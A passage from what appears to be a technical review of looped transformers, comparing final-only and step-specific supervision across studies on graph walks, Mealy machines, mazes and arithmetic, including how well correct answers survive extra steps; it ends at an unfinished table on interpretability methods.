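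One reason may be that old results become unusable. When Liang and colleagues copied a newly computed entity to a later position, the correct next entity reached an average probability of 0.650. When they copied the same entity after further internal steps, that probability fell to 0.038, even though the output layer could still identify the copied entity in 96.9% of cases. To redo a failed hop, the model would have to both remember the earlier entity and restore it to a usable form.

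Unlike the walker in the example, the model that stores a single entity rarely continues from the wrong entity after an error. Its next readout was the result of applying the next relation to the wrong entity in only 2 of the 64 walks with 29 relations and in none of the 21 failed walks with 19. At the first error in the longer walks, the most probable entity had an average probability of only 0.035, so the model usually had no clear wrong entity to continue from. Each entity in the graph also has only some of the relations, so the next one in the list may not apply to the wrong entity. The errors persist because later steps depend on a damaged state, which often doesn't represent any particular entity.

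A model that refines a complete candidate can repair its errors, but it may not. In the path example, correcting one node always helps with the next, whereas correcting one digit in a Sudoku grid can create new conflicts that remain until several other digits change too. A wrong grid can therefore become a fixed point. Es'kin and Smorkalov add loss terms that push a similar model towards a stable state, and report 93.7% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. Stability helps a model keep a correct grid, but it could also make a wrong one harder to correct, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate these effects.

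The models also had different opportunities to learn to correct errors. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model receives repeated losses, so it trains on its own wrong grids. The chain-following model received a loss only on its final answer, and by the end of training it rarely made errors on chains of the trained length, so it had few wrong states to learn from. This could explain part of the difference in recovery, but the two models also differ in task and architecture. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the same model on the same task with each loss, starting both versions from the same wrong states, and counting how many errors each one permanently corrects.

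## Which step-by-step procedure does each loss teach?

Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same task with either final-only supervision or step-specific targets to find out which procedure each loss teaches. Both losses produced models that reached the same answer after eight steps, but the models behaved differently on the ninth.

### Five matched pairs

The task is a larger version of the walk from A to C. The graph has ten nodes, each with one arrow in and one arrow out, and the model runs a block of two transformer layers eight times to find the node eight hops from the start. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models. Both models in a pair started from identical weights and saw the same examples in the same order for 20,000 updates. The final-only model had a loss only on the eighth readout, and the stepwise model also had a target for each earlier hop.

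The researchers then ran every model for one more step than in training, on 512 new graphs. They scored only the 4,137 walks whose eighth, ninth and tenth hops ended on different nodes, because short cycles in some graphs bring a walk back to the same node. On every scored walk, all five final-only models repeated the eighth node, while all five stepwise models moved on to the ninth.

Neither loss covers a ninth step. The stepwise models took an extra hop there because neighbouring targets are always one hop apart and the ninth step uses the same weights as the other eight. It is less clear why the final-only models held the answer. They may have reached it before step 8 and had to learn to keep it. Final-only training doesn't always produce models that hold their answer. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), three final-only models fell from 100% accuracy to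 about 22% when they ran extra steps.

### Steering a frozen block

The ninth readout shows what a model does by default, but its weights may be capable of other moves. To look for them, Wu and colleagues froze the block and put a small trainable map J in front of the ninth step:

h₉ = F(J(h₈)), where J(h) = h(D + AB) + b.

Here h is the vector of 256 numbers at one position in the input. The diagonal matrix D rescales each number, A and B mix the numbers through a 48-dimensional bottleneck, and b adds a constant. J acts on each position separately, so only the frozen block can look up an arrow stored at another position. The researchers trained separate maps to make the model stay where it was, advance one hop or advance two hops. The table gives the average accuracy at the ninth step.

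| Target | Final-only, no map | Stepwise, no map | Final-only with map | Stepwise with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One hop | 0% | 100% | 66.5% | 100% |
| Two hops | 0% | 0% | 50.5% | 13.2% |

The one-hop comparison favours the stepwise models because they already advance one hop without a map. The two-hop comparison is more informative because neither group advances two hops by default. The final-only model did better in all five pairs, with accuracy between 29% and 66%, compared with 6% to 21% for the stepwise models. A random guess would score 10%.

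Wu and colleagues conclude that J selects among computations that the block learned in training and doesn't create new ones. This is consistent with the losses, since the stepwise loss penalised any readout that ran ahead of one hop per step, while the final-only loss allowed a model to move two hops at once. The researchers acknowledge that a different kind of map might have got more out of the stepwise models. The larger total weight of the stepwise loss may also have contributed.

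Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion without changing the loss. They trained five final-only models to follow up to eight hops in six steps, then fitted one-hop and two-hop maps to each. The table compares the moves visible in each model's readouts with its accuracy when they used the same map to steer two consecutive extra steps.

| Model | Default movement | One-hop map, used twice | Two-hop map, used twice |
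|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 3 | Mostly two hops per step | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| Seed 5 | Mostly two hops per step | 17.7% | 84.6% |
| Seed 7 | Mostly two hops per step | 19.8% | 91.7% |
| Seed 6 | Two hops per step, then one | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| Seed 4 | Irregular | 83.2% | 28.8% |

The three models that moved two hops at a time were easy to steer by two hops and hard to steer by one. They differed from the other two only in random seed, so models with the same architecture, task and number of steps learned different procedures from final-only training.

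Wu and colleagues also examined how the maps work. An attention layer computes a pattern of weights that determines which positions it reads from. In three models chosen because they used both step sizes, they copied the second layer's pattern from a run steered by two hops into a run steered by one. This raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, so the map works largely by changing where the block reads.

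Steering soon fails when it is repeated. In the seed 6 model, the one-hop map was right 99.6% of the time on the first extra step, about 56% on the third and about 10% on the eighth. A map trained for repeated use works for longer. The researchers fitted such maps to twelve final-only models on eight-node graphs, training them to produce the next node on the walk at each of 16 steps. On new graphs that formed a single cycle, accuracy was 97% over steps 9 to 16 but 35% over steps 17 to 32. A final-only model can therefore be made to walk one hop at a time, but only for about as many steps as the map was trained on.

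### Deleting antonyms

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in Ouro, the looped language model that Zhu and colleagues had already trained with a loss on every step. The new task starts with a list of 24 words forming 12 antonym pairs. At each turn, the rule deletes the leftmost pair of adjacent antonyms and closes the gap. From "wet fast slow dry rich poor", it first deletes "fast slow", then "wet dry", then "rich poor". The model has to name the pair deleted at a given turn.

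Two versions of Ouro, each with four internal steps, were trained for 500 updates. The stepwise version learned to name the first deleted pair after step 1, the second after step 2, and so on. The final-only version was given a request for one of the first four deletions and trained only on its answer after step 4. By step 3, it answered 255 of 256 requests correctly, including 63 of the 64 requests for the fourth deletion, so it didn't need one step per deletion.

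Neither version could answer any request for deletions 5 to 8. Wu and colleagues then froze both versions and fitted a map to each, using requests for deletions 1 to 8. The model still had only four steps, and the map acted after each one. With the maps, the final-only version answered 98.0% of requests for deletions 5 to 8 on new lists, while the stepwise version answered 7.8%.

The gap is large, but the two versions were trained on different requests. The final-only version had to use the requested number to name the right pair, whereas the stepwise version was always asked for four deletions and could be trained without using the number. Fitting and testing the maps then required both versions to respond to different numbers. The stepwise version was also more constrained by the four-step limit. At one deletion per step it can't reach the fifth pair, so its map had to change the number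 of deletions per step as well as extend the range. Each loss had only one model and one map, so the size of the gap could also depend on the particular training run.

The task can also be solved without deleting anything. Each word appears once, and the pairs nest like brackets, so the kth pair to disappear is the one completed by the kth word whose antonym has already appeared. In the example, those words are "slow", "dry" and "poor". A model can check all the words for earlier antonyms in parallel and then count to k. To go from the fourth deletion to the eighth, it would only have to count further. Wu and colleagues don't establish that the final-only version works this way, but it would explain both the early answers and the success of the map. The stepwise targets trained Ouro to report the deletions one at a time instead.

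### How final-only models spend their steps

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied final-only training on a similar task, a walk of 1 to 15 hops around a cycle of 16 nodes. They varied the number of steps while keeping the total computation at 32 layers, running two layers 16 times, four layers eight times, or eight layers four times. To follow the walk, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify each node on the path using the model's hidden state.

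On eight-hop walks, two of the three 16-step models examined advanced about one hop per step and finished by step 12. The eight-step models also averaged about one hop per step, but they spent about two steps on the first hop and later made two hops in one step. The four-step models made several hops in a single step. These results cover only the models that answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, which were two or three of the five in each design.

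Twelve hops forward around a cycle of 16 nodes reach the same node as four hops backward, but a model with 16 steps still passed through all twelve forward nodes. The training schedule may have encouraged the longer route. Training used only one-hop questions for the first 7,000 updates, and the maximum then rose gradually to 15 hops. A model that has already learned to follow one arrow can answer questions with more hops by repeating that operation.

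Even so, not every model learned a clear sequence of hops. In the third model with 16 steps, the probes never found hops 2 to 7, yet the model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly. Wu and colleagues saw similar variety in twelve final-only models trained to follow up to eight hops in eight steps. In five of them, the most common readout advanced one hop per step. In two, it advanced two hops per step, reached the answer early and stayed there. In the other five, it paused or changed pace.

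Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the model uses the nodes that the probes find. They ran two walks over the same arrows from different starting nodes and copied the hidden state at the answer position from the first run into the second. In two of the three models tested with eight steps, copying the state after step 2 was enough to make the model give the first walk's answer every time. In the third, the copy had to come after step 6.

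They then copied a state between runs with different arrows. A model that stores only its current node should continue from that node along the new arrows. Only one of the five models continued this way more often than chance, and it did so in at most 19% of cases. The hidden state therefore guides the rest of the walk, but most of these models weren't simply looking up the next arrow from a stored node.

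None of these looped models had a repeated target, but Sesodia and colleagues tested a similar loss in ordinary transformers with 32 separate layers. None of five such models learned the task at the learning rate that worked for the looped models. When the final-answer loss was also applied after layers 8, 16 and 24, two of the five learned it. In those two, the nodes of a four-hop walk became detectable one after another, starting at layer 10 in one model and layer 16 in the other, so scoring the final answer early did not make them skip the intermediate steps.

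Training every step on the same target can make a model produce the answer earlier when the task has no chain of dependent steps. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), models trained to recall facts could give nearly their final answer after one step if every step had a loss and its own readout. Models with a loss only on the final output took about two to seven steps to get that close. Recalling a single fact may need only one lookup, whereas each hop of a walk depends on the one before.

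### The number of steps sets the pace

If models trained only on their final output do more of the computation in each step when they have fewer steps, the training schedule should make it possible to control how much they do per step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with running totals in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*. In the simplest version, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the model has to say at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In harder versions, each symbol stands for a rearrangement of some objects, and the model has to give the combined rearrangement up to each position. The loss covers every position but only the last internal step.

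The trained models solved these problems from left to right. With each step, the correct part of the output grew by a fixed number of positions, which the researchers call the model's frontier speed. To process n symbols in T steps, a model needs a speed of at least n/T, and the models learned almost exactly that speed. The table gives the results for rearrangements of four objects. Its last column shows the share of a 64-symbol input, twice the longest in training, that the correct part covered when the model had 2.5 times its usual number of steps.

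| Steps for n symbols | Required speed | Learned speed | Models | Share of 64 symbols solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 4 | 55% |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 4 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2 | 0% |

All of these models were trained with a loss on only the final output, but they ranged from failing on longer inputs to handling nearly all of them. The fast models had learned to process the training inputs in few steps, and their procedure failed on longer inputs even with extra time. Processing one symbol per step worked best, and the models learned it without step-specific targets, although a trainer setting such targets would probably choose the same pace.

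The models' speed matched the required speed less closely on other tasks. Models that tracked odd and even never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per step, however many steps they had. On the task with 60 possible rearrangements, models that needed to cover 4 positions per step covered only about 2.5. On the graph walk, two of Wu and colleagues' models moved two hops per step when one was enough. Zhang and colleagues' loss scored every running total, which may keep a model closer to a steady pace than Wu and colleagues' loss, which scored only the last node.

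A model's pace can also change after it has learned the task. Zhang and colleagues continued training models that solved one position per step, but with a much tighter limit of roughly log₂ n + 3 steps. The models adapted in all four runs on each of two tasks, and their speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0 positions per step on one task and to 2.4 on the other. Switching from the tight limit to n steps slowed the models from 2.4 to 1.2.

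The tight limit gave the model about eight steps for 32 symbols, which was enough for a faster procedure. A model could combine neighbouring symbols into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, covering all 32 symbols in five steps. The final-only loss permits this, but the looped models still worked from left to right, even when the researchers added position labels that the faster procedure would need. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing, since ordinary transformers learn parallel procedures on these tasks. A looped model may therefore be very unlikely to learn a procedure that its loss permits.

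Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the model process one symbol per step by revealing the first symbol at step 1, the second at step 2 and so on. In some runs they added a loss at every step on the symbols revealed so far. Revealing the symbols gradually worked for odd and even. It failed on the set of 60 rearrangements, with and without the extra losses, although final-only training with the whole input visible succeeded in 8 of 22 runs. The extra losses were never tested with the whole input visible, so the result doesn't show that step-specific targets caused the failure.

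Both approaches failed on the largest set, the 120 rearrangements of five objects. The models succeeded in all ten attempts after long initial training on two-symbol inputs, which taught them to combine two rearrangements before they had to chain many. In this case, the order of the training examples mattered more than which steps had a loss.

### Removing the labels after training

Step-specific targets can also be a temporary aid. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) converted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small ordinary language model, into a looped one by repeating the middle 12 of its 24 layers. The model had to follow a table of rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve" for a given number of hops. At first, the loss compared each step's readout with the name reached by that step. For the last 1,000 updates, it scored only the final answer.

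The model kept its procedure after the labels were removed. On problems of one to four hops, 625 of 640 readouts up to the answer were still correct. When Shapiro ran the model past the answer, 357 of 384 extra readouts gave the next name in the chain, and only one repeated the answer. A second version, which trained only 6 million added weights instead of 180 million, did slightly better, with 636 of 640 readouts correct up to the answer and 380 of 384 extra readouts giving the next name.

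The procedure survived partly because the final-only loss produced almost no gradient to change it. A model that moves one hop per step already gives the right answer at the scored step, so its loss is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues' models changed pace because, under a new step limit, the old pace no longer produced the right answer in time. A thousand updates under an unchanged requirement are therefore a weak test of whether the labels had a lasting effect.

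Temporary labels were enough to teach this model a step-by-step procedure, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were necessary, because Shapiro didn't train a looped version on final answers from the start. The closest comparison was an ordinary version of the same model that learned to answer directly, which scored 27.7% on problems of 1 to 14 hops, compared with 84.0% for the looped model. That difference combines the effects of looping, step-specific labels and a longer training history.

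The learned procedure worked beyond the labelled problems, up to a limit. Shapiro defined a model's reach as the number of hops at which accuracy falls to about 71%.

| Longest chain with labels | Reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hops | 5.75 | 1.44 |
| 6 hops | 9.01 | 1.50 |
| 8 hops | 11.61 | 1.45 |
| 12 hops | 17.93 | 1.49 |

The model trained with labels up to 12 hops scored 85.9% on chains of 16 hops but only 10.9% on chains of 22. Both figures come from a single training run. Each extra hop required an extra step, and Shapiro set the number of steps by hand, so the results don't show whether the model could work out when to stop.

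Training on labelled steps doesn't by itself guarantee that a model can solve longer problems. Shapiro also trained an ordinary version of the model to write its intermediate names as text. It got 127 of 128 problems right at ten hops, 13 of 128 at 11 hops, and none from 12 to 14. The looped model averaged 53.1% across 11 to 14 hops. Both had learned to produce the intermediate results, but the looped model could continue the procedure for longer. Their training histories differed, so looping may not be the only reason.

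### Why neither loss always gives the more general procedure

A procedure can generalise to longer problems by taking more steps, or by taking the same number of steps and doing more in each. The matched graph models differ in much the same way. Stepwise models are ready to continue a walk when given another step, while final-only models are easier to steer into going further in one step. The antonym test required more deletions but kept the number of steps at four, so it favoured models that could vary how much they did per step. Shapiro gave the model a step for every hop, so doing a fixed amount per step was enough.

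Step-specific targets fix what each readout should be and therefore how fast the answer advances, but they don't fix everything in the hidden state. The accuracy of Shapiro's models collapses soon after the labelled range, which would not happen if the intermediate readouts had fully determined a procedure that worked at any length. The targets also don't teach a model to stop unless some of them repeat the finished answer. A trainer could add such targets by running short problems for extra steps.

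With final-only supervision, the pace depends on the step limit, the order of the training examples, the architecture and chance. A model can find a better procedure than the trainer had in mind, as may have happened with the antonyms. It can also learn a fast procedure that fails on longer inputs, and otherwise identical training runs can produce different procedures. A trainer who wants one hop per step can encourage this by setting the step limit to the number of hops, but has to check whether each trained model learned it.

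The stepwise graph models may be weak at two-hop moves because of the targets Wu and colleagues chose, rather than because of step-specific supervision in general. With targets two hops apart, a model would presumably advance two hops by default and be harder to steer by one. It would also finish an eight-hop walk in four steps instead of eight, provided the block could learn to follow two arrows in one pass. None of these studies compared targets with different step sizes, so they can't show how much of the disadvantage comes from teaching a fixed procedure and how much from teaching a slow one.

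## Does a correct answer survive further steps?

The extra steps that let a model correct a wrong answer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. A user can rarely tell whether the current answer is right, so extra steps are safe only if the model keeps an answer that is already right.

### Recall and progressive training

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) studied overthinking in convolutional networks that repeat one block. Earlier networks of this kind could solve slightly larger problems than those in training, but their accuracy collapsed when they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues trained their own networks to solve small problems in up to 30 steps, then tested them on larger problems with more steps. The tasks were mazes, chess puzzles and the running odd-or-even count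 that Zhang and colleagues later used.

The first remedy was recall, which feeds the problem back into the block at every step so that the network can rebuild a damaged state. Bansal and colleagues let a network with recall solve a maze, set its state to zero after step 50, and found that it solved the maze again. When they replaced its state with one from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input. Such a network can both correct errors and keep right answers, because it moves towards the same solution whether its current state is wrong or right.

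The second remedy, progressive training, starts the scored part of a run from a state that the network itself has produced. With m as the maximum number of steps, each update works as follows:

1. The program draws a number n from 0 to m − 1, and a number k from 1 to m − n.
2. It runs the network for n steps without recording gradients.
3. It runs k more steps from the resulting state and scores the readout against the solution.
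4. It combines this loss with the loss from an ordinary run of m steps: L = (1 − α)L_full + αL_progressive.

This gives the network practice at improving unfinished or damaged states. It also makes the step count a poor guide to what the network should do next, which discourages behaviour that works only at a particular step.

After training on 9 by 9 mazes, networks without recall failed on 59 by 59 mazes. Recall alone gave 83% accuracy, and adding progressive training raised this to 97%. On 512-bit strings, networks with recall reached about 97% with or without progressive training, but took roughly twice as many steps without it. On chess puzzles, only networks with both recall and progressive training kept their accuracy over many steps, while the accuracy of the others declined after about 70 steps.

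One variant keeps the random exit but removes the random start. Bansal and colleagues set α to 1 for the bit strings, so fixing n at 0 leaves plain random-exit training with full gradients. That version solved 90.3% of the 512-bit strings, compared with 97.1% when the start was also random.

### Positions, steps and the Mealy machine

Low accuracy after many steps can mean that a model lost the correct answer or that it never had it. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* distinguishes these cases with a task in which a simulator computes the correct result at every point.

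The task is to run a Mealy machine, which reads one symbol at a time. For each current state and symbol, its rules give a next state and an output. A turnstile is a small example that outputs 1 when somebody gets through.

| Current state | Symbol | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Open | 0 |
| Locked | Push | Locked | 0 |
| Open | Coin | Open | 0 |
| Open | Push | Locked | 1 |

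Starting from "locked", the symbols coin, push, push lead to the states open, locked, locked and the outputs 0, 1, 0. The two pushes have different outputs because the first push changes the state from open to locked.

The machines in the study have four, six or eight states. Each input contains a machine's rules, its starting state and up to 32 symbols. At each symbol's position, the looped transformer must give the state and output after that symbol, and an answer counts as correct only if both are right. The model runs one internal step per symbol and can look only at earlier symbols. It learns to work from left to right, so the answer at position k first appears at step k.

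The researchers compared three losses: one on the last position, one on all positions, and one on a single position chosen at random for each example. All three apply only to the readout after the last internal step. The study therefore varies which positions have a loss, and in other runs when the model exits, but it doesn't test every-step supervision. (It uses the name "final-only" for the first loss alone, although none of the three scores an earlier step.)

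They then ran the trained models past step 32 on inputs of 32 symbols. The table shows averages over three training runs per loss. The first three result columns give accuracy at the last position.

| Positions with a loss | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | All 32 positions right at step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| One at random | 100% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

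The models trained with a loss on only the last position had fallen to 60.8% accuracy by step 33. They had solved all of these inputs one step earlier, so they failed to retain some of their correct answers. Random guesses at both state and output would be right about 9% of the time.

Training on one random position outperformed training on all positions because of a single run. Two of the three models trained on all positions still scored 100% at step 96, while the third scored 46.5%. Both methods outperformed training on only the last position much more clearly. In a larger set of six runs each, models trained on all positions scored 97.9% at step 64, compared with 30.5% for models trained on only the last position.

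The choice of positions to score affects whether a correct answer lasts, because the model can't see later symbols. It computes position 5 the same way whether the input has five symbols or 32. A loss on the last position scores position 5 only in five-symbol inputs, at step 5, when the answer has just appeared. If the loss covers all positions, it also scores position 5 at step 32 of a 32-symbol input, so the answer has to last another 27 steps.

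None of the losses in the table score position 32 after step 32, so models that keep that position's answer until step 64 must be applying what they learned at earlier positions, which use the same weights.

### Random exits and truncated gradients

Another experiment varied the exit step while scoring only the last position. During training, six models always ran four more steps than the input had symbols, and six ran between zero and eight more, chosen at random. Both groups averaged four extra steps. On 32-symbol inputs, accuracy at step 64 was 30.0% with the fixed exit and 85.6% with the random one.

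The random-exit model did better in all six pairs, although scores for the random-exit models ranged from 57% to 100%. At step 36, where the loss was applied to the fixed-exit models, those models scored higher, 94.0% to 87.3%. Only five fixed-exit models and four random-exit models mastered the trained lengths.

Training with a fixed number of extra steps may only teach a model to finish later. When the exit was always at two steps per symbol, models scored 100% on 32-symbol inputs at step 64 but 2.9% at step 32. They had slowed to about two steps per symbol, so training gave them little practice at keeping a correct answer through further steps. A random exit makes it harder for a model to slow down this way, because it would not have finished by the early exits.

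To test gradient truncation, the study adapted progressive training to the same transformer. Half of the loss came from a full run with eight extra steps and half from a run with a random exit. In one version, the gradient of the random-exit run stopped at a random point, as in Bansal and colleagues' method. In the other, it went back to the first step. Both versions used the same examples and exits, and each was trained three times.

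All three models trained with full gradients reached 100% accuracy at step 32 and averaged 97.9% at step 64. Of the three trained with truncated gradients, two never exceeded 60%, so they had failed to learn the task rather than forgotten the answers. The third reached 100% at steps 40 and 48 but fell to 26.6% by step 96.

This doesn't overturn the earlier success of progressive training in convolutional networks, because the adaptation changed the architecture, the range of exits and the balance between the two losses. Huang and colleagues found that truncation made language models more stable over extra steps. Truncation may be poorly suited to running a Mealy machine, because the machine's final answer depends on up to 32 exact transitions and the truncated loss provides no training signal for those before the cut.

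Random exits mainly preserved correct answers at the position where the loss was applied. At step 64, the three full-gradient models had all 32 positions right on only 29.6% of inputs, compared with 96.0% for models trained on a random position. Better retention didn't reliably extend to longer inputs. On 64 symbols at step 64, the models trained on the last position averaged 97.8%, ahead of 85.9% for those trained on a random position and 76.7% for those trained on all positions. By step 192, the last-position models had fallen to 17.1%, while the models trained on all positions still scored 72.7%.

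### An answer can last before its state is ready

A model might be able to safely stop computing at a position once the answer there is correct and will stay correct. The Universal Transformer does something similar when it halts a position and copies its state unchanged to every later step. The Mealy-machine study tested freezing as early as possible, holding the state at position k fixed from step k onwards while later positions kept computing.

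The state at that moment affects the rest of the run. In ten models trained on the last position, the researchers copied the state at position 8, step 8, from one input into another with the same machine and the same later symbols. In all 237 pairs where this should have changed a later result, across all ten models, the answers at positions 9 to 32 followed the first input exactly when each was read at the step where it first appears.

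Even so, freezing each state as soon as its answer appeared ruined the computation. The table shows accuracy at the last position for the two kinds of model that retained answers best. The last row comes from a maze network that Bansal and colleagues released.

| Model | No freezing | Frozen at once | One step later | Two steps later | Four steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on one random position | 100% | 4.1% | 80.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
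| Random exit, full gradients | 99.9% | 6.3% | 20.2% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Maze network, 9 by 9 | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

When the researchers saved each answer outside the model at the point where its state would have been frozen, but didn't freeze the state, nearly all the saved answers were correct. Freezing did harm because other positions needed those states as input.

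Position 3 was the first to fail. By the time the model computed the answer at position 3, the run differed from a normal one only in that position 1 had missed one update after already reaching the right answer. In models trained on the last position, that missing update alone cut accuracy at position 3 to 68%. The errors then spread along the sequence.

A state also has to match its neighbours' stage. In six models trained on all positions, the researchers took position 16's state from step 16 of one run and inserted it into another run at step 20. Position 17 never followed the inserted state. When they also reset position 17 to its own state from step 16, it followed the inserted state in 94.6% of cases. Since the model has no labels for positions or steps, its changing states may carry information about order or timing, which freezing would disrupt. The experiments don't establish whether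 this is the cause.

The maze network had no fixed schedule for each pixel, so the researchers froze each pixel after the last step at which its answer changed. Without freezing, the network solved all 32 mazes at every step from 25 to 120, but it solved none when each pixel froze immediately after its last change. Stopping each position separately can therefore fail even in a model that keeps its finished answers. Stopping the whole network at step 30 did no harm on these mazes, because no part of it still had to compute. These results come from a single trained network, though it differs from the transformers in both task and architecture.

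### Learning which exits to train

Random exits need a range, and Kuo and colleagues tested whether a model can learn one. After each step, a small layer reads the average hidden state and gives rₜ, the chance of stopping there if the run hasn't stopped already. The probability of exiting at step t, for steps before the limit, is

πₜ = rₜ(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₜ₋₁).

The program randomly picks one exit and trains the block on the readout at that step. It also makes that exit more likely if the loss is below the recent average and less likely if the loss is above it. Another term keeps the choice of exit random. Without this term, the exits collapsed to a small number of steps, and accuracy on long sums fell from 45.0% to 12.5%.

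The tasks were binary addition, checking nested brackets, listing the distinct symbols in a sequence, and copying. Training used lengths below 20, and the table gives accuracy on lengths from 20 to 60. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy at the best step for each example, which can only be picked by knowing the answer. The second is the accuracy at the step the method itself would use.

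| Exit in training, for length n | Addition | Brackets | Distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always n | 22.1% / 14.3% | 66.6% / 34.2% | 78.5% / 64.5% | 68.7% / 43.8% |
| Random, within five steps of n | 30.9% / 29.6% | 88.2% / 85.4% | 73.2% / 68.8% | 55.9% / 54.4% |
| Learned | 45.0% / 39.2% | 97.5% / 93.2% | 82.8% / 77.5% | 43.2% / 41.3% |

With a fixed exit, models often had the right answer at some step but not at the step whose output a user would read. Both kinds of random exit made this less common. Kuo and colleagues also found that addition models trained with random exits changed their predictions less from one step to the next. These results come from 32 runs per method for addition and 18 for the other tasks, far more than in the Mealy-machine study.

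The copying task shows that a model can be stable without being correct. With learned exits, accuracy at the chosen step was nearly the same as at the best step, but both were low. The model had learned a procedure that didn't work on long inputs, and it followed it consistently.

### Updates that go too far

An extra step can also do harm even when it starts in a useful direction. In *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined single steps in Ouro and Huginn. They measured support for a reference answer at the hidden states before and after a step, and at points on the straight line between them. For maths problems, support is the average log probability of the tokens in a written solution.

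Let D be the change in the hidden state and α the fraction of it that the model takes. Near the start, the gain in support is approximately

q(α) = Aα + Qα²,

where A is the initial slope and Q reflects how the slope changes. Suppose that A = 0.4 and Q = −0.5. A small move helps, since the slope is positive, but the full step changes support by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The best fraction is −A/(2Q) = 0.4, which gives a gain of 0.08, and a quarter step gives 0.07.

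In all nine combinations of model and task that Guo and colleagues tested, some updates started in a helpful direction but still reduced support for the correct answer. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro normally runs four steps. Adding a fifth reduced support on 364 of 500 maths problems, and in 179 of these the update had started in a helpful direction. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing how a short text continues, only 261 of 5,771 harmful updates had started that way.

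Across four sets of problems, taking a quarter of the step raised support above its starting level in 72.2% to 83.2% of the selected overshooting updates. Choosing the fraction from A and Q did better. On Ouro's GSM8K test problems, it rescued 406 of 431 such updates, compared with 306 for the quarter step.

Guo and colleagues don't present this as a ready method for running models. Calculating A and Q requires the reference answer, and at each token the model received the preceding words of the correct solution. The gains also apply only to the immediate readout, before the block runs again on the shortened state. Most of the available improvement came from choosing the better of the two original states. The losses in support were often small. On the maths problems, the fifth step lowered the average log probability by about 0.009 per token, a fall of roughly 0.9% in probability, which needn't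 change an answer from right to wrong.

### What a repeated target should do

Scoring every step against the final answer should help a model keep a correct answer that it reaches before its last step. If a model runs 12 steps and finds the answer at step 8, the losses at steps 9 to 12 all penalise it for abandoning that answer. Final-only supervision penalises a wrong answer only at step 12, so the model can avoid the penalty by reaching the answer later, which would increase the loss if every step were scored.

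Training on every step can teach the model to hold a correct answer only if steps remain after it reaches one. If the hardest problems take all 12 steps, they give no practice at this, though easier problems may. Gradient truncation preserves this training signal, because each later step can learn from its own loss to turn one correct state into another. Step-specific targets don't provide this signal unless some of them repeat the finished answer, as seen in Wu and colleagues' stepwise models.

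Kuo and colleagues provide the closest direct test. On binary addition, they averaged the losses at all the steps in a window instead of exiting at a random step within it. The window ran from five steps fewer than the number of digits to five steps more, and the target at every step was the full sum.

| Steps with a loss, for n digits | Accuracy at the best step | Standard deviation across runs | Accuracy at step n |
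|---|---|---|---|
| Step n | 22.1% | 9.9 points | 14.3% |
| One random step in the window | 30.9% | 5.9 points | 29.6% |
| Every step in the window | 27.6% | 3.9 points | 26.2% |

Repeating the target across the window made training more consistent and nearly closed the gap between the best step and step n. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the gradient at each step has a part that nearby steps share and a part specific to that step. If the specific parts are unrelated and none is larger than B, averaging over m steps reduces their squared size to at most B²/m, or B²/11 for an 11-step window. The shared part does not necessarily lead to a procedure that works on longer sums, which may be why the random exit was less consistent but more accurate.

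The window leaves out the early steps of long problems, and training every step on the same target may work less well. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues gave every step a loss, with larger weights on later steps. These models solved 72.5% of 512-bit strings, compared with 97% for the group's main method. They solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 mazes. Losses at early steps reward finishing small problems quickly, which may favour procedures that don't scale to larger ones, as with the fast models that Zhang and colleagues trained. These results provide little evidence about whether a model keeps a correct answer, because a model that fails on a larger maze may never have solved it.

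Models trained with a target at every step can still lose correct answers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model sometimes solved nearly complete Sudoku grids and then made them wrong again, even though its training scored every segment against the solution. Ouro was also trained with a loss at every step, yet its fifth step reduced support for the correct answer on most of the maths problems. Neither model was compared with a matched one trained only on the final output, so training on every step may still have made these errors less common. Measuring that effect would require running matched models of both kinds past their last trained step and counting the correct answers each loses.

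## Do the readable intermediate answers show how the model computes?

A readout after every internal step gives an observer a list of intermediate answers, such as the nodes D, B, E and C on the four-hop walk from A. Treating that list as a record of how the model found C combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that an observer can decode each node from the hidden state. A stronger claim is that the model uses the node, so that replacing it with another would change what follows. The strongest is that the sequence explains the result, meaning that the model uses each node to find the next and has no other way to find C.

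The weakest claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a model finds C in its first step by combining arrows in parallel, and also writes D, B, E and C one after another into a part of its state that only the output layer reads. Every readout would be correct, but erasing E would leave the final answer unchanged.

### Probes, lenses and patches

Researchers have several tools for testing these claims.

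| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
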